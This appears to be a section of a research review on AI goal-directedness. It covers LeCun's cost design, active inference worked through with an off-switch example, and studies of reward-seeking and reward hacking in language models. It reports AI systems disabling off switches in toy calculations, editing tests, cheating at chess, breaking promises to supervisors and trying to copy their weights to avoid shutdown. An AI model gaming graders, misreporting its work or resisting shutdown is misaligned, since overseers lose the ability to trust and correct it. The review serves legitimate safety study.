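The word "energy" has two meanings in this design. The world model, the proposal's building block, learns an energy that is low when a possible future fits the past. The cost module's energy measures the agent's "discomfort". Part of it, the intrinsic cost, is fixed and could include terms for damage, low battery charge, boredom or human pain. A second part, the critic, learns to predict future intrinsic costs.

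LeCun calls a cost a negative reward but considers the design closer to optimal control, the engineering field that computes the best actions from a known cost. In reinforcement learning, the agent usually discovers its reward by trying actions in the world. In LeCun's design, the agent can calculate how changing its plan would change the predicted cost. Most of its training consists of prediction.

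That difference affects how the agent learns, but not whether it has a goal. LeCun argues for specifying an objective instead of a fixed behavior because "the agent may adapt its behavior to satisfy the objective despite unexpected conditions", which is what the rerouting test for goal-directed behavior measures.

LeCun has also presented such systems as "controllable and steerable". The design partly supports this claim, because developers write the intrinsic cost themselves, so they don't have to guess what goal training has produced, and they can add safety guardrails as further costs. To prevent drift toward bad behavior, LeCun wants neither learning nor outside interference to change the intrinsic cost, but this would also make a mistake in it hard to correct.

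Steven Byrnes argues in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that the costs LeCun suggests would lead to instrumental drives. An agent that minimizes hunger, measured by its battery charge, has a reason to make sure people can't refuse to recharge it. An agent that minimizes pain has a reason to control anyone who might cause it, and a curious agent has a reason to escape people who give it dull work.

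Byrnes says removing these three costs wouldn't be enough, because useful goals such as designing a better solar cell create similar incentives. Treating the agent well wouldn't be enough either, since it might cooperate only until it had a better option. LeCun suggests adding costs that encourage empathy, such as one that is low when the agent sees people happy. Byrnes replies that nobody knows how to write such a cost reliably. If it depended on people's apparent joy and their praise for the agent, the agent could lower it by keeping them permanently drugged.

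Byrnes had to guess how LeCun would implement empathy. In Byrnes's version, the cost module scores video directly, whereas LeCun's takes its input from the perception module and the world model. A cost based on the agent's understanding of a scene might be harder to fool. But if that understanding keeps changing as the agent learns, a fixed cost formula could gradually come to measure something else.

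Guardrails also have to outweigh everything the agent could gain by violating them. Suppose the penalty for a missed coffee is 1, and there is a 50% chance that someone presses the switch, which shuts the robot down for good. If the robot plans only for the next coffee, a guardrail penalty above 0.5 stops it from disabling the switch. If it plans for the next 100 coffees, the penalty must be above 50. An infinite penalty would protect the switch however far ahead the robot plans, but the robot could still lock the door to keep people away from the switch, unless the guardrail covered that too.

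## Active inference

An active inference agent has a model that assigns a probability to every possible observation, and it adjusts its beliefs and actions so that the model and the observations agree. It has no separate cost function, unlike LeCun's proposed agent, which minimizes one that its developers write. The neuroscientist Karl Friston developed active inference to explain how brains work, and researchers have since used it to build artificial agents.

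### Surprise and free energy

The surprise of an observation $o$ is defined as $-\ln p(o)$, where $p(o)$ is the probability that the agent's model assigned to it. If the model was certain of the observation, the surprise is 0, and if it gave the observation a 1% chance, the surprise is about 4.6.

An agent usually can't compute its surprise, because it would have to add up every possible cause of what it observed. Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel (2009), in *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?*, therefore use a number it can compute, the variational free energy:

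$$F = \mathbb{E}_{Q(s)}\big[\ln Q(s) - \ln p(o,s)\big] = -\ln p(o) + \mathrm{KL}\big(Q(s)\,\|\,p(s \mid o)\big)$$

Here $s$ is the hidden state of the world, $Q(s)$ is the agent's current belief about it, and $p(s \mid o)$ is the belief it should have according to Bayes' rule. The KL divergence is never negative, so the free energy is never lower than the surprise.

In the earlier example, a driver's log reports a dead off switch. The overall chance of such a report was 0.36, so the robot's surprise on reading it is 1.02. If the robot keeps its initial belief that there is a 10% chance the switch is dead, its free energy is 1.09. Updating to the correct 25% lowers the free energy to 1.02, which equals the surprise. The robot can't lower it further by changing its belief, but it can act to change what it observes next.

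The formula has the form of an expected energy minus an entropy, with $-\ln p(o,s)$ as the energy. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022) explains that this quantity differs from the free energy of statistical mechanics because its entropy is that of the agent's beliefs about the outside world.

### Choosing a plan

An agent that is choosing a plan $\pi$ hasn't yet seen the results, so it averages over the observations it predicts. This gives the expected free energy, which Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, writes in two ways. The first is risk plus ambiguity:

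$$G(\pi) = \underbrace{\mathrm{KL}\big(Q(o \mid \pi)\,\|\,P(o)\big)}_{\text{risk}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{Q(s \mid \pi)}\big[\mathcal{H}(P(o \mid s))\big]}_{\text{ambiguity}}$$

Risk measures how far the predicted observations are from the preferred ones, $P(o)$. Ambiguity measures how uncertain the observations would be even if the agent knew the hidden state. *Active Inference as a Model of Agency* (Da Costa, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone who has lost her keys at night and looks first under the streetlight, where she can tell whether they are there.

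The second version contains preferred outcomes and information gain:

$$G(\pi) = -\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{Q(o \mid \pi)}\big[\ln P(o)\big]}_{\text{preferred outcomes}} - \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{Q(o \mid \pi)}\big[\mathrm{KL}(Q(s \mid o,\pi)\,\|\,Q(s \mid \pi))\big]}_{\text{information gain}}$$

The agent favors plans that lead to observations it prefers and plans that help it learn about the hidden state. The two versions are equal if the agent updates its beliefs correctly.

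$P(o)$ encodes the agent's goal. Although the model's probabilities are predictions during perception, during planning $P(o)$ specifies what the agent is supposed to observe, whether or not it is likely. *Scaling active inference* (Tschantz, Baltieri and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a blood temperature of 37 °C. An animal with this preference acts to stay warm because a low temperature would be surprising under its model.

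Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, describe this as reversing the usual planning question. The agent assumes that it achieved its goals and infers which actions it most probably took. A model conditioned on an outcome makes the same kind of inference, but a user supplies the outcome with each request, while an active inference agent's preferences are part of the agent.

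### Matching a distribution at the off switch

Suppose a developer gives the coffee robot a preference of 0.9 for seeing coffee and 0.1 for being shut down without it. The robot can see which of these has happened, so there is no ambiguity and only the risk matters. Disabling the off switch makes coffee certain, while walking past gives coffee half the time:

$$\text{Risk}(\text{disable}) = \ln\frac{1}{0.9} \approx 0.11$$

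$$\text{Risk}(\text{walk past}) = \tfrac12 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.9} + \tfrac12 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.1} \approx 0.51$$

The robot disables the switch. This drive is instrumental, because if the switch doesn't work, both plans have a risk of 0.11 and the robot has no reason to disable it. In some versions of active inference, the robot chooses each plan with probability proportional to $e^{-G}$ instead of always taking the best one. It would then disable a working switch 60% of the time.

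A weaker preference for coffee reverses the choice.

| Preferred probability of coffee | Risk of disabling | Risk of walking past | Plan with the lower risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.61 | Disable |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.51 | Disable |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 0.22 | Equal |
| 0.7 | 0.36 | 0.09 | Walk past |
| 0.6 | 0.51 | 0.02 | Walk past |

A robot that maximizes reward disables its off switch if coffee has any positive reward and disabling the switch carries no penalty. The active inference robot tries to match a preferred distribution over outcomes. If that distribution gives coffee a 70% probability, getting coffee for certain is further from it than having a 50% chance of coffee.

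This robot leaves the switch alone because it prefers to miss some coffees, not because it defers to the person who might press the switch. If the switch didn't work, the robot could lower its risk from 0.36 to 0.09 by flipping a coin and pouring the coffee away on tails.

The result also depends on where the preferences come from. Kiefer points out that some formulations replace separate preferences with the agent's own predictive model, averaged over its possible actions. Coffee arrived in 60 of the 100 human runs, so a robot that took its preferences from those recordings would prefer to get coffee 60% of the time and would walk past the switch. If it then updated its preferences from its own runs, that figure would fall toward 50% and the robot would keep walking past. A robot that started with a preference for getting coffee 90% of the time would disable the switch, get coffee every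 time and come to prefer coffee even more strongly.

### The dark room

An agent that wants to avoid surprise might do best to find a dark, silent room and stay there. Critics conclude that animals must want something else, because they don't do this. *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) discusses the objection as a conversation between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher.

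The reply is that surprise always depends on the agent's model. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* distinguishes an environment in which little changes from one that contains what a particular agent expects. Through evolution and learning, people have come to expect food, water and company, so a long stay in a dark room would be monotonous but very surprising under their model. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* adds that a bat might find the room quite normal.

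The coffee robot illustrates the reply. If it shut itself in a closet, it could predict with certainty that it would see no coffee. With a preference of 0.9 for coffee and 0.1 for no coffee, this plan has a risk of $-\ln 0.1 \approx 2.30$, much higher than the risk of either disabling the switch or walking past it.

The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith repeated the objection in a recent book, and a review of *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* gave the same reply, that what counts as surprising differs between species and individuals. *The Problems with Prediction* divides the objection into several concerns, including whether such theories remain testable when their supporters apply them very broadly.

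The reply answers that concern only for a designed agent, because the developer has written down its preferences and anyone can work out what it will do. With an animal, a theorist can see that it left the room and then credit it with a preference for leaving. Minimizing surprise doesn't explain the animal's behavior until someone has specified, on grounds other than that behavior, what the animal prefers.

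### Whether preferences are rewards under another name

Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, worked out when an active inference agent behaves like a reward maximizer. They use a Boltzmann distribution to turn a reward $R$ into preferences over states, $C_\beta(s) \propto e^{\beta R(s)}$, where $\beta$ sets how strongly the agent prefers high-reward states. With a reward of 1 for coffee and 0 for a shutdown, the robot prefers coffee with probability $e^\beta/(1+e^\beta)$. It starts disabling the switch when $\beta$ passes $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$, where this probability reaches 0.8. As $\beta$ grows without limit, the agent puts all its preference on the states with the highest reward. Da Costa and colleagues prove that the plan with the lowest expected free energy then also maximizes expected reward. If several plans tie, the agent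 takes the one that leaves the most states open.

The theorem assumes that the agent knows how its actions change the world and infers hidden states exactly. The result also depends on how the agent plans. The standard method scores fixed sequences of actions and is guaranteed to maximize reward only when planning one step ahead. A recursive method called sophisticated inference works backward from the last step, computing what the agent would do in each situation it might reach. It maximizes reward over any finite number of steps.

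*Sophisticated Inference* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the difference between ordinary and sophisticated active inference with a three-armed gambling machine. One outer arm wins money and the other loses it, but the player doesn't know which is which and can't switch after choosing one. The middle arm pays nothing but reveals the winning arm. Every fixed sequence of pulls has the same expected payoff, because a sequence such as "middle, then left" ignores what the middle arm reveals. An ordinary active inference agent pulls the middle arm first because it is informative, while a sophisticated agent also counts the money it will win by using the information.

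The game is a problem only for agents that commit to a sequence in advance, although the paper presents it as a problem for agents that choose by expected payoff. If a win is worth $1 and a loss costs $1, a reward maximizer that plans to act on what it learns expects $1 from starting with the middle arm and $0 from starting with either of the others. Friston and colleagues note that sophisticated inference becomes a known form of reinforcement learning in the limit of very strong preferences. Outside that limit, an active inference agent also seeks information that the task doesn't require.

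When each action has only one possible result, the equivalence holds even without strong preferences. An appendix to *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy action-state path space* (2022) shows that recursive active inference in this case maximizes an ordinary discounted return, where the reward for each state is the logarithm of its preferred probability. Conversely, Da Costa, Zhao and colleagues argue that any reinforcement learning algorithm that meets their theory's assumptions can in principle be rewritten as active inference.

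When results are uncertain, however, no reward for outcomes can reproduce preferences of moderate strength. At a preference of 0.7, the robot ranks a coin flip between coffee and shutdown (risk 0.09) above certain coffee (0.36) and certain shutdown (1.20). Rewards for the two outcomes can't produce this ranking, because the expected reward of a coin flip lies halfway between them. This ranking violates independence, one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. The robot is still goal-directed, but its goal is a distribution of outcomes in which it gets coffee 70% of the time.

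Millidge and colleagues show that minimizing free energy does not naturally lead an agent to seek information, although supporters of active inference often present it that way. When they extend the formula for variational free energy to future observations as directly as possible, the resulting quantity penalizes information gain, so an agent that minimizes it explores as little as it can. The expected free energy is this quantity minus the information gain, and they conclude that the drive to explore is there "by construction".

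In the off-switch example, walking past lets the robot learn whether someone will press the switch, which lowers that action's score by $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ (lower is better). Without this information term, walking past scores 1.20 instead of 0.51 at a preference of 0.9, and the robot disables the switch at every preference above 0.5 instead of only above 0.8. Between 0.5 and 0.8, the robot therefore leaves the switch on only because of a term that free energy minimization alone doesn't supply.

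Millidge and colleagues propose starting instead from the principle that an agent should make the future it predicts match the future it wants. The principle keeps the information term and gives the same risks as before for the coffee robot. But it is a design choice, and a developer could choose a different principle.

### Agents that researchers have built

In a 2009 paper, Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel set out to show that an agent can learn useful behavior without a reward. They described the goal as a distribution of desired states and tested the idea on the mountain car, a standard problem in which a car is too weak to drive straight up a hill and must first back up the opposite slope. Their agent solved it without any quantity for reward, value or utility, though a person still had to choose the desired states.

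Another of their simulations comes closer to testing for goal-directed behavior. They made an agent expect to move along a Lorenz attractor, a looping path that never exactly repeats. Without the agent's actions, the simulated world would have brought it to rest. The agent's expectation was so firm that it moved along the path instead of revising its beliefs. When the researchers pushed it with an outside force, its actions canceled the push and its path hardly changed. When they turned its actions off, the same force moved it around at random. This shows that an expectation can work as a goal, although resisting a push is a simpler ability than finding another route.

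Tschantz and colleagues used neural networks to apply the theory to harder control tasks. Like V-JEPA 2, their agent plans by repeated sampling. It generates 1,000 candidate plans in each of ten rounds before every action. In the mountain car environment, it explored more of the possible states than an agent that only sought reward or one that added random noise to its actions.

They also tested it on balancing a pendulum and making a simulated one-legged robot hop. It learned both tasks from about a tenth as much experience as a standard reinforcement learning method. But the environment supplied a reward, which the agent received as one of its observations. The researchers also set its preferences so that a larger reward was always better, and switched off its search for information. The agent was therefore learning a model of the world and planning for the highest reward, so these tests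 provide little evidence about active inference without a reward.

AXIOM, which researchers at the company VERSES introduced in 2025, also has a scalar reward. It learns simple arcade-style games within 10,000 steps of play by modeling them as objects that move and collide. It learns to predict the points each game awards, and chooses plans based on both the points and the information it expects to gain.

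### Curiosity, empowerment and survival

An active inference agent with preferences can develop instrumental drives in the same way as any other planner. Its search for information might produce drives even without a preferred outcome. Researchers usually describe these as curiosity, which is a drive to learn, and empowerment, which is a drive to have control. Empowerment is the most information that an agent's actions could carry about what it later observes:

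$$\mathcal{E} = \max_{p(a)} I(a;o)$$

Suppose a robot that stays on can go to any of three rooms. If it has disabled its off switch, its choice determines where it ends up, and its empowerment is $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits. If it walks past the switch instead, it gets turned off half the time and its choice then makes no difference, so its empowerment is 0.79 bits. A robot that maximizes empowerment therefore disables the switch, even though it has no task such as fetching coffee and no preference among the rooms. Curiosity can have the opposite effect, because the robot finds out whether someone will press the switch by walking past it.

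In *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments*, Kapelko (2026) proposes that these two drives cover all the familiar instrumental goals. Kapelko assigns resource acquisition and freedom from interference to empowerment, and self-preservation to both drives together. The other three goals on the list, including self-improvement, could come from either.

Kapelko informally checks whether either of two labels fits each of six goals, and the labels are so broad that one usually does. The paper doesn't derive the goals from the formulas or test whether an agent with these drives would pursue them. Kapelko acknowledges that the paper's definition of agency rests on "rather weak formal grounds" and that nobody has a precise list of instrumental goals.

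Kapelko's definition of curiosity as a search for prediction errors also has a problem. An agent that is curious in this sense could watch television static forever, because it would never learn to predict it, and watching would not help it reach any other goal. Tschantz and colleagues avoid this by rewarding the agent for what it learns instead of for how wrong its predictions were.

Kapelko also argues that agency is likely to emerge during the training of large models, because the function that describes it is smooth and easy to optimize. But this has no effect on a network trained to lower a different function. The paper would need to show that lowering an ordinary prediction loss also leads toward curiosity and empowerment.

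The case for a survival drive is stronger. Kiefer notes that active inference models of living things usually contain preferred values for quantities such as temperature, and the agent acts to stay close to those values. If a developer gave a robot a preference of 0.99 for observing that it is switched on, the robot would disable its off switch even with no coffee to fetch. Survival would then be part of its goal, like battery charge in LeCun's design, so the drive would remain even if the robot completed its task another way.

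The 2022 appendix shows that this takes little preference. Suppose an agent likes all the states in which it is alive equally, gives no probability to any other state, and can never return once it has left them. Minimizing expected free energy then amounts to surviving for as long as possible, which is the agent's only goal.

The main part of that paper drops preferences. Its agents seek the greatest variety of future actions and states, and they avoid death because a dead agent has no more choices. They behave as if they had goals, without being given a task or a reward. Kiefer objects that this depends on treating death as a state in which nothing varies. A real body decays and mixes with its surroundings, which increases disorder, so an agent that wanted only variety should find death attractive. To prevent this, the agent's model has to separate the agent from its environment and count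 only the agent's own choices. The original assumption fits a robot that is switched off better than a dead animal, since the robot just stops acting.

### The claim about everything that persists

This section has so far treated active inference as a way to design agents. In *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019), Friston makes the much broader claim that anything that persists and remains distinct from its surroundings behaves as if it minimized free energy. The boundary between the thing and its surroundings is a Markov blanket, a set of states through which all influence between them must pass.

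*Bayesian Mechanics for Stationary Processes* (2021) illustrates the idea with simulated systems that receive a surprising stimulus and then return to their usual states. As they return, their free energy falls almost steadily on average, though it can rise briefly. Nobody gave these systems a goal, and their "preferred" states are the ones they usually occupy.

In this sense, a marble at the bottom of a bowl prefers to be there, and it rolls back if someone pushes it. If a barrier blocks its way, it stops there instead of going around. The marble fits the description but fails the rerouting test for goal-directed behavior. Shah's objection to the coherence argument applies here too. If every persisting system minimizes some free energy, then the fact that a particular system does so is no evidence either way about whether it pursues a goal.

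Critics also dispute the claim itself. In 2022, the philosopher Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues argued that its supporters confuse two uses of Markov blankets. In statistics, a Markov blanket is part of a model and shows which variables a researcher can ignore. Supporters of the free energy principle treat it as a real boundary around a living thing, but the mathematics alone can't justify that.

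In 2022, Miguel Aguilera, Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley tested the free energy principle's assumptions on some of the simplest systems to which it could apply. They found that the assumptions held only in a narrow range of cases, which required a symmetry between perception and action that living things rarely have. They also found that one step in the derivation equates the change in a system's average state with the average of its changes, although the two can differ even in these simple systems.

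These criticisms undermine the idea that an AI system must be trying to preserve itself merely because it continues to exist. They don't affect the designed agents, whose programs compute an expected free energy and choose plans that lower it.

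## Reward-seeking in systems that were never rewarded

A language model that has never received a reward could still learn the idea of a grader, and a tendency to please it, from training text that describes rewards, graders and AI systems that cheat.

### Reward-seeking, reward hacking and metagaming

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and bases its behavior on what it believes the grader rewards. The grader could be a reward model during training, a scoring program during a test, or a monitor during deployment. The definition applies whether the model values approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification.

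Reward hacking can occur without reward-seeking. If a grader checks the coffee robot's deliveries by weighing the cup, and the robot has learned to bring cups of cold water, it is reward hacking. To find out whether it is also reward-seeking, we could convince it that the grader now measures temperature. A robot with a fixed habit would keep bringing cold water, while a reward-seeking robot would heat it. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* makes the same distinction, treating rote habits such as hardcoding the answers to faulty tests as reward hacking.

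A companion article, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), distinguishes reward-seeking from "metagaming", or reasoning about feedback or oversight that comes from outside the prompt's scenario. A model can work out that someone is probably grading it and still ignore what the grader wants. A reward-seeking model may rely entirely on what the prompt says about the grader. In one case, a user asked a late training checkpoint of OpenAI's o3 for a random odd number. The prompt also contained a stray block of data describing a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

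### Does reward become the goal?

Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) argues that a system trained on rewards need not want rewards. In policy gradient methods, the reward weights each update. It strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded action, and these need not involve any thought of reward.

Suppose a trainer presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts away trash. Early in training, the robot recognizes trash and reaches for it, so the rewards strengthen those abilities. If the robot later learns what the button does, it has no reason to press it, because doing so would train the robot to press buttons and put away less trash.

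Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer only if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward. This is a stricter standard than Højmark and colleagues use. A model that writes code in whatever style it predicts the grader will score highly may still choose working code over reward.

One objection is that training favors the policies that earn the most reward. Turner replies that training equally favors policies that achieve anything that reliably comes with reward, such as a clean floor. He and Scott Alexander both point out that evolution selected people for reproduction without making it their overriding goal.

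Turner's argument is about policy gradient methods that don't plan. Critics point out that an agent that plans using an explicit reward function clearly does target reward. *Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)* accepts a narrow version of Turner's claim, that current methods don't necessarily produce a system that acts to maximize reward, but adds that researchers aim to build systems that do.

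Turner has since withdrawn his 2022 argument that an agent would learn about reward too late for reward to become its main goal. A language model already understands the concept when reinforcement learning begins, so training can strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. He also suggests that models may learn from text that smart AIs always chase reward, and then behave that way themselves. If so, reward-seeking could begin before a model receives any reward.

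He still predicts that reinforcement learning won't spontaneously produce a reward optimizer. Most reward hacking exploits a flaw in the task and doesn't tamper with the reward signal. In a 2024 experiment that gradually nudged Claude toward rewriting its own reward function, the model did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials. Other researchers reply that the distinction matters little in practice if a model will do almost anything to make a task look finished.

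### Measuring reward-seeking by changing beliefs

A model that wants to please its grader and a model that wants to help its user behave the same way when the grader rewards helpfulness. Højmark and colleagues tell them apart by changing what the model believes about the grader. They train two copies of a model to predict synthetic documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader $G$ prefers a coding style $f$, such as double quotation marks, and another authority $D$, such as users, prefers the opposite style $\neg f$. The other copy's documents reverse the two preferences. If $R$ is how often a copy writes in style $f$, the measure is

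$$\text{gap} = R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f).$$

A positive gap means the model favors the grader's preferences. The documents need to include a second authority because a model that learned only the grader's preferences might treat them as the users' preferences too. The documents also never describe how an AI responds to these preferences, so the model can't copy a response from them. Capable models sometimes recognize a test when the prompt states the preferences, so the documents supply them instead, even though using the prompt would be simpler.

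A rate that is already close to 0 or 100% can't move much further, so the researchers also compare the logarithms of the odds. If $p$ is the first rate in the formula above and $q$ is the second, the log-odds gap is

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} - \ln\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

They applied the method to four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run that trained o3's capabilities but included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favor grew from the early to the late checkpoints, while gaps between the other authorities changed comparatively little. The increase was clear on some tests and uncertain on others, and all the evidence comes from one training run.

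In a separate test of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish its task. One set of documents said that the grader valued finished tasks while OpenAI's leadership valued honesty, and the other set said the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, grader values finished tasks | Broke the promise, grader values honesty | Log-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
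| Early | 40% | 24% | about 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | about 4.2 |

The late checkpoint's honesty depended heavily on what it thought the grader wanted. This supports the view that reinforcement learning increases reward-seeking, but imitation can increase it too. Højmark and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning alone to make OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b please its grader:

1. They told the model to act on the grader's behalf in tasks where users, developers and the grader wanted different things.
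2. They kept the runs in which its final action matched the grader's preference.
3. They removed the instruction and had the model rewrite its reasoning as though pleasing the grader were its own goal.
4. They trained the model to imitate the rewritten runs.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had separately trained gpt-oss-120b by reinforcement learning on coding tasks, where it learned to cheat by editing the tests. On short Python problems, the resulting reward hacker's gap averaged 86 percentage points in the grader's favor, up from 33 in the unmodified model. For a reward hacker based on another model, Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 to 15 points. The table compares the two ways of training gpt-oss-120b on the same problems, with users as the opposing authority.

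| Version of gpt-oss-120b | Gap in the grader's favor |
|---|---|
| Unmodified | 29 points |
| Imitated grader-pleasing runs | 81 points |
| Received rewards on tasks it could cheat on | 83 points |

By this measure, imitation produced about as much reward-seeking as rewards did. But gpt-oss-120b had gone through reinforcement learning before either experiment, and it already tended to favor the grader. Højmark and colleagues also think a small set of examples probably teaches surface patterns rather than deep preferences.

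### Learning to seek reward from documents

A cleaner test starts with models that have never received a reward. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025), Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic took models trained only to predict text and trained them further on synthetic documents. One set described a Claude that is driven to maximize reward and often reward hacks, while the other described a Claude that does what users intend and never reward hacks. Both sets discussed reward hacking without demonstrating it.

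The researchers then gave the models tasks that tempted them to cheat, such as writing a highly persuasive review of a phone. The prompts included examples of good behavior and told the models that no overseer could see their reasoning. Another model judged whether each response hacked the task and whether the reasoning aimed at reward.

| Model | Documents | Reward-seeking reasoning | Reward hacking |
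|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model | None | 0.5% | 4.7% |
| Largest model | Claude hacks | 7.3% | 9.1% |
| Largest model | Claude never hacks | 2.2% | 3.5% |
| Claude Haiku | None | 0.1% | 4.1% |
| Claude Haiku | Claude hacks | 4.5% | 7.2% |
| Claude Haiku | Claude never hacks | 0.3% | 2.9% |

Predicting text was therefore enough to produce some reward-seeking reasoning, and this effect was larger in larger models. The effect on hacking was less consistent, and the second-largest model in the main series didn't hack more after training on text about a Claude that hacks. Some of the criteria for hacking were also vague, such as whether a description of a painting used pretentious language.

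Some of the documents about a well-behaved Claude said that following the user's intent is the best way to maximize reward. After training on these documents, the largest model reasoned about reward more often but hacked less.

These models probably copied their reward-seeking from the documents, which described how Claude behaves. They behaved that way when they played an assistant, much as other pretraining text about AI changes what base models do. Højmark and colleagues avoided this by describing only what the authorities wanted. The Anthropic experiment shows that a system can learn a description of reward-seeking and act on it, but not that prediction alone leads a system to work out that pleasing graders is useful.

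Later training largely removed the worst effects. Hu and colleagues gave the Haiku models either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning aimed at helpful, honest and harmless behavior. After either kind, the models almost never tried to overwrite the tests that graded their code. The increase in deceptive behavior also disappeared, except for a small rise in one version of the reinforcement learning.

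Weaker effects remained. Models that had read about a hacking Claude still hacked slightly more, though some of these differences may be due to chance. They also reasoned about reward more often, usually by less than one percentage point. The effects tended to survive reinforcement learning better than fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues suggest this is because reinforcement learning trains the model on its own responses, which may already reflect what it read, while fine-tuning uses examples from elsewhere.

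Training can also hide a tendency without removing it. In another experiment, fine-tuning for helpfulness left all the models with very little reward-seeking. The researchers then used reinforcement learning in a simple environment that encouraged hacking. All the models learned to hack, but those earlier trained on text about Claude hacking sought reward substantially more often.

### Learning to cheat from harmless examples

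Taylor, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *School of Reward Hacks*, gave models demonstrations of reward hacking instead of descriptions of it. Their dataset contains 1,073 short conversations covering 35 kinds of low-stakes task. In each one, a user requests a piece of work and explains how they will judge it. The assistant then gives a poor answer that scores well, for example by packing an email with polite phrases because the user plans to count them. The researchers filtered out harmful and dishonest answers.

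They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 and three other models on these conversations and compared them with the original models and with models fine-tuned on examples without hacking. The models trained on hacking scored higher than both other groups on all but two reward-hacking tests. These models chose less knowledgeable graders, who were more likely to overlook a bad answer, and when asked to write their own reward function, they wrote one that gave the highest score.

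GPT-4.1 also learned to attempt hacks in a setting very different from its training data, which contained only single answers. When it played chess against a program through a computer terminal, it tried to cheat in 94% of games. But when the prompt told it to cheat, its success rate fell from 27% before the training to 8% after. The models trained without hacking had a similar problem, so the short format of the examples was probably the cause.

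Because the dataset always rewarded the assistant for including something, the models may have learned to do whatever the grading criteria mention, which is a cruder rule than "get a high score". The researchers later reported some evidence for this. On some questions, the trained models were worse than the original model at avoiding a behavior when told that the grader would punish it, whereas a reward-seeking model should have been better.

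The reward hackers also resisted shutdown more often. When the researchers told GPT-4.1 that it would be shut down and its parameters deleted, it sometimes tried to copy them elsewhere. None of its training examples were about shutdown, whereas the fine-tuned models discussed earlier had examples that argued for their own survival. GPT-4.1 may have inferred that staying on would help it, or the examples may have moved it toward the character of a badly behaved AI, which it had learned in pretraining. The second explanation fits its other new behavior better, since it also wrote fantasies about dictatorship and told users to poison their husbands, neither of which would earn a higher score.

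GPT-4.1 didn't show this wider misbehavior when the researchers trained it only on the coding examples, but it did when they mixed the full set of hacks with many ordinary conversations. Any effect on character therefore seems to depend more on the variety of the hacks than on their share of the training data.

### Learning to cheat from honest solutions

A model can learn to hack even if every solution it imitates is honest. In *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, researchers gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems that each included one incorrect test. They prompted it to pass the tests even if this meant writing a special case for the wrong one, and warned that it wouldn't be rewarded otherwise. The model cheated in 28% of its attempts.

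The researchers discarded every attempt that involved cheating, leaving 146 examples, and trained GPT-4o-mini to imitate them. When they kept the prompt that encouraged cheating in the training examples, the model later cheated less. When they replaced it with a neutral prompt, the model cheated significantly more than before training on new problems of the same kind.

The likely cause is the reasoning that came before the honest solutions. Half of the examples mentioned the tests, and about a third stated an intention to pass them. One discussed a workaround for the incorrect tests before giving the correct solution. With a neutral prompt, the model learned to think this way without being told to.

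A simple calculation shows how honest endings can lead to more cheating. The rate of cheating is the chance that a model considers cheating times the chance that it then goes through with it. Suppose the training raises the first chance from 10% to 40% and halves the second from 50% to 25%:

$$0.10 \times 0.50 = 5\% \quad\longrightarrow\quad 0.40 \times 0.25 = 10\%$$

A model that already considered cheating 90% of the time would have less room for that rate to rise, so the same training could make it cheat less. The researchers found this pattern when they trained other models on GPT-4o-mini's honest solutions. GPT-4o cheated more afterwards, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had started with high rates, cheated less. All of them still cheated more than they did after training that kept the original prompt.

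Turner, who mentored the project, thinks the result supports his 2022 view that training strengthens the thinking behind an action as well as the action. Testing this directly would require training on the solutions without the reasoning, which the researchers hadn't done. They also didn't vary what the model believed about its grader, so the experiment shows reward hacking but not necessarily reward-seeking. They are almost certain that this process isn't why leading models hack today.

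*Confusion around the term reward hacking* cites both this experiment and the work on documents as evidence that a model can game its tasks even if no faulty reward taught it to. So removing every faulty grader from training would not guarantee an honest model.

### How rewards compare with imitation

In 2026, another group of researchers used reinforcement learning to train gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 on varied coding tasks with exploitable graders. The models found hacks without any documents or demonstrations to teach them. Before trying a hack, gpt-oss-120b often wrote "let's cheat". It learned, for instance, to replace the program that ran the tests with one that always reported success.

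The hacking spread to some new tasks, mostly those that resembled the training, but the models often gave up after one failed exploit. They showed essentially no misbehavior on tests of sabotage, cooperation with malicious people or pretending to be aligned, even when the training prompt described reward hacking as profoundly unsafe and the model learned from the rewards to do it anyway. The researchers think the models learned a collection of tricks without acquiring a strong drive for reward, but acknowledge that longer or better training might have produced one.

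The same researchers also fine-tuned both models on examples of bad behavior, following an earlier experiment with insecure code, and the models then misbehaved much more widely. Imitation changed these two models' general behavior more than rewards for cheating did.

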